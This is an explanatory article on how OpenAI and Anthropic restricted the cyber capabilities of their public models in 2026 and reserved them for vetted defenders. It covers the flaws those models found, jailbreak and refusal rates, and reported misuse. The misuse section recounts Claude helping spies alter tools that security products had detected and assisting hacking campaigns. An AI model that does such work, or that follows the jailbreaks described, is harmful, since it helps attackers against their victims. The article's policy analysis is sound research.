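# Restricting dangerous cyber capabilities in public AI models and reserving them for vetted users

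## What does limiting a model's cyber capabilities mean?

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, have become very good at computer security work. The strongest can find unknown flaws in a program and write code that uses them to break in. Defenders want this skill so they can repair software before anyone attacks it, while criminals and hostile states want it to carry out attacks. In response, two American companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), have spent 2026 dividing access to their models into two levels. Any customer can use the public models, which have the more dangerous cyber functions blocked or reduced. Only users whose identity and work the companies have checked can use the versions with fewer of those blocks.

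"Limiting cyber capabilities" can mean changing the model itself, using the software around it to block some uses, or restricting who may log in. The difference matters because each kind of limit fails in its own way.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do something its owner does not allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes one. OpenAI's researchers had used a security model, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, to examine V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. V8 gains speed by translating that code into machine instructions as the page runs and leaving out safety checks that look unnecessary, but in one spot it left out a check it needed. When a page converted a missing value ("undefined" in JavaScript) to a whole number, the result could be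 unexpectedly large. If the page then used that number as a position in a list, V8 could skip the check that the position was inside the list. The page could then read or overwrite memory that belonged to something else.

An exploit is the code, or the sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. In this case, a serious exploit needed more than one vulnerability. V8 confines its working memory to a restricted area called a sandbox, and an attacker with only the first vulnerability stays inside it. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber found a second vulnerability that allowed an escape. Chrome has a further sandbox beyond that one, so even the two together would not have given an attacker control of the whole computer, but attackers build such exploits by adding one vulnerability at a time.

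Google did not yet know about either flaw, so both were zero-days, meaning vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. OpenAI's researchers checked the findings and reported them to Google before publishing the details, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Google then issued a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and the compiler bug was listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE‑2026‑15903. Machines that haven't installed the patch remain vulnerable, and attackers can often find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

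A thief would have done almost everything in this story the same way. The thief would search the same code and also want a working exploit, which the defender needs to prove that the flaw is real and to judge how urgently it needs fixing. The two differ only at the end, when the defender reports the flaw to Google. Skills like this are dual use, meaning they are useful for both defence and attack, depending on who uses them and with what permission. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a programmer cleaning up before a release or from someone who has stolen the code.

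Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found one of these flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. The flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The maintainers have since patched it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). If an attacker had found it first and kept it secret, OpenBSD's users would have had no patch to install.

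### The model and the product around it

A model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets by training. Most customers of OpenAI and Anthropic never have that file and instead use a product built on the model, either an app or an API (the interface through which a customer's software sends requests and gets answers). The model runs on servers that the company or a cloud partner controls, and other software screens requests, keeps records and checks what each account is allowed to do.

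A public AI product can block cyber capabilities that its underlying model still has. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos has the cyber safeguards lifted. When Anthropic ran offensive cyber tests on Fable with its filters set to block, and without trying to trick them, Fable made no progress. Yet more than 95% of Fable sessions in Anthropic's early data never set off a filter, and Anthropic rates Fable's performance in those sessions as effectively the same as that of Mythos. Anyone who finds a good enough jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, can therefore use Fable to hack as well as Mythos can.

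The November successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keep the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists scores of 74.6% for Fable, the public model, and 75.3% for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific computer work, and attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

### Four places for a limit

The deepest way to limit a model's cyber capabilities is through training. A developer could try to keep hacking out of the training material so that the model never learns the skill. But Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which suggests that it would be hard to remove the skill without also weakening ordinary programming. Developers can also use training to increase cyber capabilities, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT‑5.6‑Cyber extra training in finding zero-days and building exploit chains.

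Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, which changes what a model will do without removing what it can do. OpenAI trains its public models to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as one for help with stealing credentials, but clever prompting can sometimes get around this training. On the cyber jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT‑5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests. The newer and stronger GPT‑6 Astra refused 91.5%, so about one request in twelve still got through this layer of protection.

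Classifiers are smaller automated systems, separate from the main model, that read requests and answers and flag or block the ones they score as dangerous. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than refusing them outright, and tells the user. This arrangement is called fallback. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the rationale is that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

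Developers can also restrict who may use which capabilities. The developer checks a customer's identity and line of work, then assigns an access tier, which sets the cyber tasks the customer may do and under what conditions. These rules address the user's purpose, which training, refusals and classifiers all handle badly. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for them on the ground that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. They work only while someone controls the servers, because anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without an account for the developer to check.

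Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, removes many of the filters that block cybersecurity prompts on its commercial models (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*, 2026). But removing filters alone made little difference when OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced work, such as developing exploit chains or bypassing a login. GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with every safeguard on and 2.0% with the system's filters removed. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. The models' refusals were therefore the main obstacle to these requests. OpenAI ran the test itself and used riskier requests, so the results are a poor guide to everyday defensive work, where the filters may well be the main nuisance. The test also measures whether a model answered, not how good the answer was.

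### Three policies that people confuse

People say that a company has "withheld" a model when they may mean any of three policies, and the costs differ.

The strictest limit is not to release the model at all. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability in a model it was then calling Astra. OpenAI then delayed the release for some weeks in August 2026 while it strengthened the protections. During such a delay, outsiders cannot use the model for anything, including programming and science that have nothing to do with break-ins.

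A developer can instead release the model with cyber tasks blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The public gets most of the model's value immediately, and safety depends on how well the blocks work. Or the developer can give approved users a less restricted version, such as Mythos 5 or GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. Safety then depends on choosing those users well and monitoring what they do.

Much of the confusion arises because companies combine these approaches. Mythos Preview, in April, had no public version and none planned, but eleven outside partners and more than 40 other organisations could use it. This could fairly be described as either a refusal to release the model or a release to about fifty organisations. By June Anthropic had moved to Fable, a restricted public model, and Mythos, a less restricted one for approved users. Anthropic was now selling a class of model to the public, with filters,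 nine weeks after it had thought that class unsafe for general sale.

OpenAI was already selling GPT‑5.4 to the public when it offered vetted users a more permissive variant, GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a week after Anthropic's April announcement. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. It also contrasted OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of individuals with Anthropic's much shorter list. Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos 5, is Fable 5 with some safeguards turned off, whereas OpenAI's "Cyber" models have had further training.

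### From GPT‑2 to the access tiers of 2026

OpenAI held back a language model before the current worry about hacking. In February 2019 it announced GPT‑2, a program that could continue any text a user typed, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that November. Critics thought OpenAI had been too cautious. A staged release gives researchers time to study a model, but it ends in publication, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

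The researcher Toby Shevlane set out an alternative in *Structured Access* (2022). The developer keeps the model and lets people use it at arm's length, through an interface that limits what they can do with it and makes it harder to copy or alter. OpenAI had already offered GPT‑3 in roughly this way, through an API, from 2020. What the companies added in 2026 was a set of different cyber permissions for different people, and they added it quickly:

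- 5 February: OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that eases cyber limits for users who pass identity and trust checks.
- 7 April: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, which gives Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work.
- 14 April: OpenAI widens Trusted Access and offers GPT‑5.4‑Cyber to its most closely vetted users.
- 7 May: OpenAI begins a limited preview of the next such model, in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Daybreak also starts in May.
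- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved defenders.
- 1 July: Both models are back after an interruption that followed US export controls, as Poireault reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).
- 10 August: OpenAI adds two access tiers to Daybreak, Blue for general defensive work and Red for vulnerability research and exploit testing.
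- 3 September: OpenAI releases GPT‑6 Astra, its first model at the Critical cyber level according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Daybreak organisations get it first and paying customers soon after, per Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
- 6 October: Anthropic replaces a single level of verified access with three, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page names Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access.
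- 5 November: OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model for finding exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes.
- 9 November: Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) renews the pair, with Fable for all users and Mythos for organisations that pass verification.
- 17 November: OpenAI releases two new public models, GPT‑6.2 Astra and Sol, on the date given by Rojas in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).
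- 1 December: OpenAI (2026) opens GPT‑6 Cyber to eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service through Daybreak Red, and announces GPT‑6.2 Cyber.

Anthropic launched its public and restricted versions together in June and again in November. OpenAI releases its cyber-trained models after its public ones, nine weeks later in the case of GPT‑6, presumably because each needs its own training and testing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) described GPT‑6.2 Cyber as "coming soon" to Amazon's service. Eligible customers are due to get it early, but OpenAI had not announced a price or a date for full availability when the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 published *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026) on 2 December.

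## Why withhold the most dangerous cyber capabilities?

Anthropic and OpenAI defend their access tiers with much the same argument. OpenAI wants trusted defenders to have its best models before attackers use AI at scale. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing because it expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

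1. The models give attackers uplift, meaning ability beyond what they get from the tools they already have. Testing this takes a comparison with what the same person could do using older software or the previous model.
2. Attackers can use a flaw faster than defenders can fix it everywhere. The relevant evidence is how long each side needs, from finding the flaw to breaking in or to updating the last machine.
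3. A public release reaches attackers and defenders at the same moment, and the developer cannot fully undo it. How far this holds depends on whether people download the model or use it on the developer's servers.
4. Giving defenders the model first therefore lowers the expected harm. For this to follow, defenders have to use their head start, and the attackers who matter must have no equally good model to turn to.

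The evidence for uplift is good. It is much thinner for the conclusion, which decides whether withholding is worth what it costs.

### Three old flaws

Anthropic's April announcement led with three flaws that Mythos Preview had found in widely used software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), gave the technical details. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail, ran the program to check and wrote a report.

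The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was in the code for TCP, a protocol that computers use to confirm that data has arrived. When another machine acknowledged a range of data, OpenBSD checked where the range ended but not where it began. An attacker could give a starting point so distant that the arithmetic overflowed, making two mutually exclusive conditions both true. OpenBSD then tried to write to an empty address and crashed. A thousand runs over the code cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Willison (2026), an independent developer, checked part of this account in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, finding the fix on OpenBSD's public list and tracing the surrounding code back 27 years. Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but still thought the restriction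 reasonable.

FFmpeg is a library that many programs use to read and write video. Its 16-year-old flaw was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. FFmpeg numbers the pieces of each video frame, and it used the number 65,535 to mean "no piece here". Ordinary video never gets near that number, but a frame built with 65,536 pieces would reach it. FFmpeg would then treat empty space as part of the picture and write a few bytes where it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

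Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four vulnerabilities into an exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. For example, one flaw might reveal where the kernel keeps its data, and another might let the attacker overwrite it. But the attacker must already be able to run programs on that machine. In several thousand scans, the model produced no Linux exploit that worked over a network.

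These three flaws are less alarming than their ages suggest, since one crashes a machine, one does very little and one requires the attacker to have some access already. A fourth, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system's file-sharing service, is stronger evidence. Mythos Preview found it and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet full control of the server, with no human help after the first prompt. An independent company had shown that Claude Opus 4.6, a model already on public sale, could exploit the same flaw with a person guiding it, so the uplift from Mythos Preview was removing the need for that guidance.

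That is still a large change if expert guides are scarce. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for a way to break into a system remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. When Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both tried several hundred times to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview 181 times.

Outside testers found a smaller but still clear lead. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a US government test of exploit writing in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. In a British government test, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*,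 Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) say the ability to build complete attack chains concerned them most, more than the ability to find flaws.

### What attackers have done with commercial models

Tests show what a model can do for a cooperative researcher, but not whether criminals and spies gain as much. The best evidence on that comes from the companies whose products they used. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that in September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude in an operation against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

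A year later Anthropic published more cases, which Martin (2026) describes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. The spies targeted more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. They tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to redirect travellers to servers they controlled, got into the mailboxes of two makers of drone parts, and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. They then had Claude work out from the kit how the system was built and who supplied its components. When security products detected the group's hacking tools, Claude helped find and change the parts that had triggered the detection.

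Criminals used it in a similar way. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters had AI search for passwords, map unfamiliar systems and steal data. One of them started with a developer's stolen token, a kind of digital key, and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. A French-speaking activist used Claude against several European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. Google's analysts found that one criminal used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours, according to CyberInsider.

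In most of these cases, people chose the victims and got in by familiar means, then used the model for the laborious work that followed. Anthropic notes that phishing, stolen credentials and exposed services remain central to successful attacks. The help on record has therefore mostly been to make attacks faster and less laborious. The exception is a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that ran an automated research programme with Claude and found several zero-days in a major security product. Access tiers are meant to prevent attackers from using models for this kind of work.

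None of the attackers described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) used the models that Anthropic now guards most closely. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and its cases involve the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. A Fable or Mythos-class model appears only once, in a case of illicit distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission. The filters may have worked, but Fable had been on sale for less than three months of that period, and attackers were evidently getting plenty done with weaker models. The sample is also limited because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and, as Martin points out, gave no overall figures. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, but these include only the misuse it caught.

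### Why the attacker has less to do

An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender who finds a flaw has to write a patch, test it, send it out and wait for users to install it. Skipping the tests is risky. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, turned this difference into a game. In each round the attacker and the defender attempt one step, and a better model makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose both have a perfect model, so that no attempt fails. The attacker finds the flaw in round one, builds the exploit in round two and strikes in round three. The defender finds the flaw, writes the patch and tests it in those same three rounds, then ships it in round four, when no user has installed it yet. In every round in which the attacker strikes,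 the damage is

d × (1 − c),

where d is the damage if every machine is exposed and c is the share of machines with the patch. That share grows only as fast as people update, and in the game a better model does nothing to hurry them.

Giving both sides the same new model therefore still leaves the attacker with fewer steps to complete, and withholding it from both changes nothing. Of the three options, only giving it to the defender first gives the defender an advantage. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker has fewer steps, and a panel of language models estimated the success rates, so the game is more useful for checking the argument's logic than for forecasting.

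The patch also helps the attacker. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits in more than half of its attempts. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Better models therefore give users less time to install an update, even when the defender found the flaw first.

A developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model, but it can switch off a model it hosts. Anthropic can do this with Fable, which went offline for a time in June. Switching a model off doesn't erase the exploits it has already written or return stolen data, so the developer still can't undo the harm from the weeks or months when the model was available.

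### Whom does withholding delay?

Even if all this is right, withholding a model slows down only the people who can't get something similar elsewhere. Commey (2026) models this objection in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. A state or a rich criminal group might steal a model's parameters, train a copy on its answers, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model, but a hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software usually can't. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders.

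Commey treats the wait for a substitute as random, with an average rate λ for each group. If a release would give a group a capability worth q, then after t years it has added

q × e^(−λt)

to what the group could expect to have under restriction. The amount shrinks with time because some members would have found a substitute anyway. With Commey's illustrative rates, an immediate release adds 39% of q to sophisticated attackers after one year and 50% to defenders. For a lone opportunist with almost no other route, λ is close to zero and release adds nearly all of it. Nobody has measured these rates, and how quickly rivals catch up is a question for the next section. The pattern is still useful. Withholding should do more against the undergraduates and the lone activist than against Russian intelligence, and it can be worth doing for that reason alone if there are enough opportunists.

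Project Glasswing offers a first real test of giving defenders a head start. Mosk compared the large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the others, and took no longer to fix reported flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' disclosed vulnerabilities within a month. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms.

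The fall is less impressive than it sounds because much of it comes from a rise in disclosures, while the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change. That unchanged number does counter the worry that a flood of new disclosures would give attackers more to work with. Mosk also sees signs that defenders were reaching flaws before attackers did, since a smaller share were already under attack when disclosed. But the study compares firms with and without the model while the public had no access, so it can't be used to estimate how many attacks a public release would have caused, which is the most important question for the case for withholding.

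### Differential access

The policy idea behind the tiers is older than Mythos. In May 2025, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, coined the term "differential access" for shaping who can use cyber-capable AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* describes three approaches, which get stricter as the capability gets more dangerous.

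| Approach | Kind of capability | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower risk, such as skills already common in free models | Anyone, with active help for important defenders |
| Manage access | Medium risk, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | Vetted defenders, under monitoring |
| Deny by default | Highest risk, such as giving a small criminal group the abilities of a state | A very few defenders, under close supervision |

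Even the strictest approach leaves some defenders with access. The report criticizes developers' earlier practice of considering how people might misuse a capability without asking which defenders could use it safely.

Restrictions can also become unnecessary as other tools catch up, so one that made sense at launch may protect nobody a year later. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, Anthropic would rate the jailbreak as severe. A jailbreak that did the same today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

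Policy writers have since turned to what defenders do with their access. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Ee and Kraprayoon, who both worked on the 2025 report, compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time but does not cure the disease. They want governments to pay for turning models into tools that a water company or hospital can run, and to pay engineers to install them. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also consider the company programmes too limited and call on the US government to lead. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes keeping attacking agents inside isolated copies of real systems and using them to train purely defensive agents, which developers could release more widely.

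### The case for openness

Security researchers were arguing about secrecy long before language models, and many concluded that it protects attackers too. A software maker that can keep a flaw quiet has less reason to fix it, users can't guard against a danger they haven't heard of, and secrecy doesn't hinder an attacker who already knows about the flaw. The same argument applies to tools. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, rely on public frameworks such as Metasploit, a free collection of working exploits. Criminals use it too, but defenders would be worse off if only criminals had such a tool.

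Carlini and colleagues cite fuzzers, programs that feed random input to other software and watch for crashes, as a precedent. When researchers first ran them at large scale, people feared that attackers would use them to find flaws. Attackers did, but fuzzing is now a routine defence for important free software. On this view, a developer that reserves its best model for chosen partners holds back the many outsiders who find flaws in other people's code. Mosk counted about 7,200 outside researchers and teams credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024, and Glasswing gave independent researchers no access. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a fully closed model can narrow the defensive benefit and leave it to the vendor's private choices. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* goes further, arguing that other strategies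 are better than tiered access because defenders still have to find and patch the same bugs.

Anthropic accepts that finding vulnerabilities and disclosing them responsibly does more good than harm, and cites the US government's view that in most cases disclosure is "clearly in the national interest". If many widely available models can already find a flaw, Anthropic says it is better for Fable to find and fix it too. In vulnerability research, it aims to block the automatic writing of exploits and the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders eventually, as fuzzing did. They defend the restriction for the period before that, when attackers might benefit more from the models.

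The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing and exploits. The open side has a good point that writing an exploit can show whether a flaw is dangerous. From reading the FreeBSD code alone, the Anthropic team might have assumed that a standard protection made the flaw harmless. They learned that it was still exploitable only because Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit. The developers' answer is to let vetted users do this work, but that doesn't help capable researchers they haven't approved.

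The history of disclosing software flaws doesn't clearly favor either side on timing. Landolt and colleagues recount an economic model in which the best policy is a deadline, rather than immediate publication or permanent secrecy. The deadline should be long enough for the software maker to produce a patch and short enough to make it hurry. The industry settled on 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Landolt and colleagues also cite research that found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software much better. Withholding a model temporarily resembles the deadline compromise, except that a model can keep finding new flaws after disclosed ones are patched. For Fable 5, Anthropic set a condition instead of a deadline. It expected to keep blocking high-risk work such as exploit development until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

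## Does withholding give defenders enough time?

Defenders keep their head start until attackers can get a similar model without approval from Anthropic or OpenAI, most easily by downloading an open-weight one. The value of withholding therefore depends on how much defenders repair before open models catch up. Several groups have measured this lag, but the data on repairs are much less complete.

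### How far behind are open-weight models?

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The estimate used Epoch's Cyber ECI, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the roughly fifteen tests included in the index in June. In some, the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In others, it must write a working exploit for a known flaw. The longest tests simulate attacks on whole networks.

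Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the leading open model, GLM‑5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That put it between GPT‑5.4 from March (157) and GPT‑5.5 from April (162). Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. Mantell and Stewart count back from October, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM‑5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish its parameters two weeks later. Attackers therefore waited closer to five months than seven.

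The index can't reliably support an estimate precise to the month, because some models' scores come from only a few tests. In June, Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. The index also provides little information about models' ability to find new flaws in source code, because the best models already scored close to the maximum on every available test of that skill.

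The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a similar result from its own tests in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks and, separately, on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. Z.ai's June model, GLM‑5.2, matched a four-month-old Claude model on the short tasks and one almost seven months old on the network attack. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI did not optimize its setup for the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the gap. The open models were also cheaper. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude and $46 with GLM‑5.2.

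By November, anyone could download a model at roughly the level Anthropic had thought unsafe for general sale in April. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with Anthropic's restricted model from June. The two performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither finished the hardest one AISI tried. Moonshot published its model's parameters five months after Mythos 5 came out, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

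Anthropic thought the head start had ended even earlier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reported that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM‑5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, however, and GLM‑5.3 is still a little behind Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. But the exact bypass rate hardly matters for a model people can download. AISI notes that anyone with the parameters can often undo such a model's training to refuse.

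Z.ai had also tried to give defenders a head start by letting selected security partners use GLM‑5.3 during the two weeks before it planned to publish the parameters.

### Rival companies

A closed model from another developer can also end defenders' head start if that developer has weak safeguards or accepts the wrong customers. In April, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* cited a report that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic. OpenAI launched GPT‑5.5 the same month, and it scored only three points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index.

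The version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received was much better at building exploits than an early version, which was very close to GPT‑5.5. Epoch AI found that tests of the early version were part of the reason some people thought the model was nothing special. The partners' version was seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT‑5.5 was two or three, so Anthropic led its nearest rival by roughly four or five months. By October the lead had gone, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT‑6 Astra were level at 171. A company that withholds its model can't count on more than a few months before a competitor has something similar, and defenders then depend on the competitor being just as careful.

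### Could smaller models find the same flaws?

Restricting Mythos Preview protected less than the publicity suggested if cheap models could already find the flaws that made it famous. Fort made this case in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* for AISLE, a company that sells its own AI security system. AISLE isolated the relevant code for the flaws described in Anthropic's announcement and showed it to small open-weight models. All eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw, according to the figures quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. One of them used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text). Another small model worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

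But cutting out the relevant code made the task much easier for AISLE's models. They were given a short passage that somebody already knew was faulty, whereas Mythos Preview had started from a whole program. AISLE's models also tended to report flaws whether or not there were any. A reader commented on the post that they had caught the flaw in 18 of 18 trials but had given false alarms in 12 of 18.

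*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes a fairer comparison by the security company Semgrep. Semgrep gave open models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT‑5.4 a set of tools and pointed them to the files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, but not to the faulty lines. Without hints, even the best of these models missed the flaws. In a follow-up, AISLE's small models found the FreeBSD flaw again but not the harder one in OpenBSD. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports Fort's answer that a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere will beat one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. That could well be true of finding flaws, but it is less persuasive once somebody has to check what the models report.

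Mythos Preview found little new in software that people had already searched thoroughly. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had used several AI scanners before they received Mythos Preview's results. Of its five findings, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. According to VulnCheck, a security company, AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw.

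Consistent with this evidence, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in building exploits, but that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Its advantage in finding them may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Withholding it therefore gave Glasswing's defenders a head start mainly in proving that flaws are exploitable and deciding which to fix first. Attackers and defenders outside Glasswing could already use older models to search for flaws.

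### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the internet's traffic, found 400 of these and another 1,600 less serious bugs. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the flaws its partners found had been confirmed or fixed, citing the rules of coordinated disclosure.

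Mozilla, which makes Firefox, did publish its repairs. Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and an early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both better models and better techniques for steering them and filtering their output, so access to Mythos Preview doesn't explain all of it.

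Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Money is another possible explanation for this increase. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and spending a similar sum on older models might have uncovered many of the same flaws.

Repairs have gone far more slowly in open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers. Claude identifies a possible vulnerability, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it and judges its severity, and the maintainer then gets a report. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the totals of reported and patched vulnerabilities for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published the latest totals on 2 November.

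| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting for one tripled.

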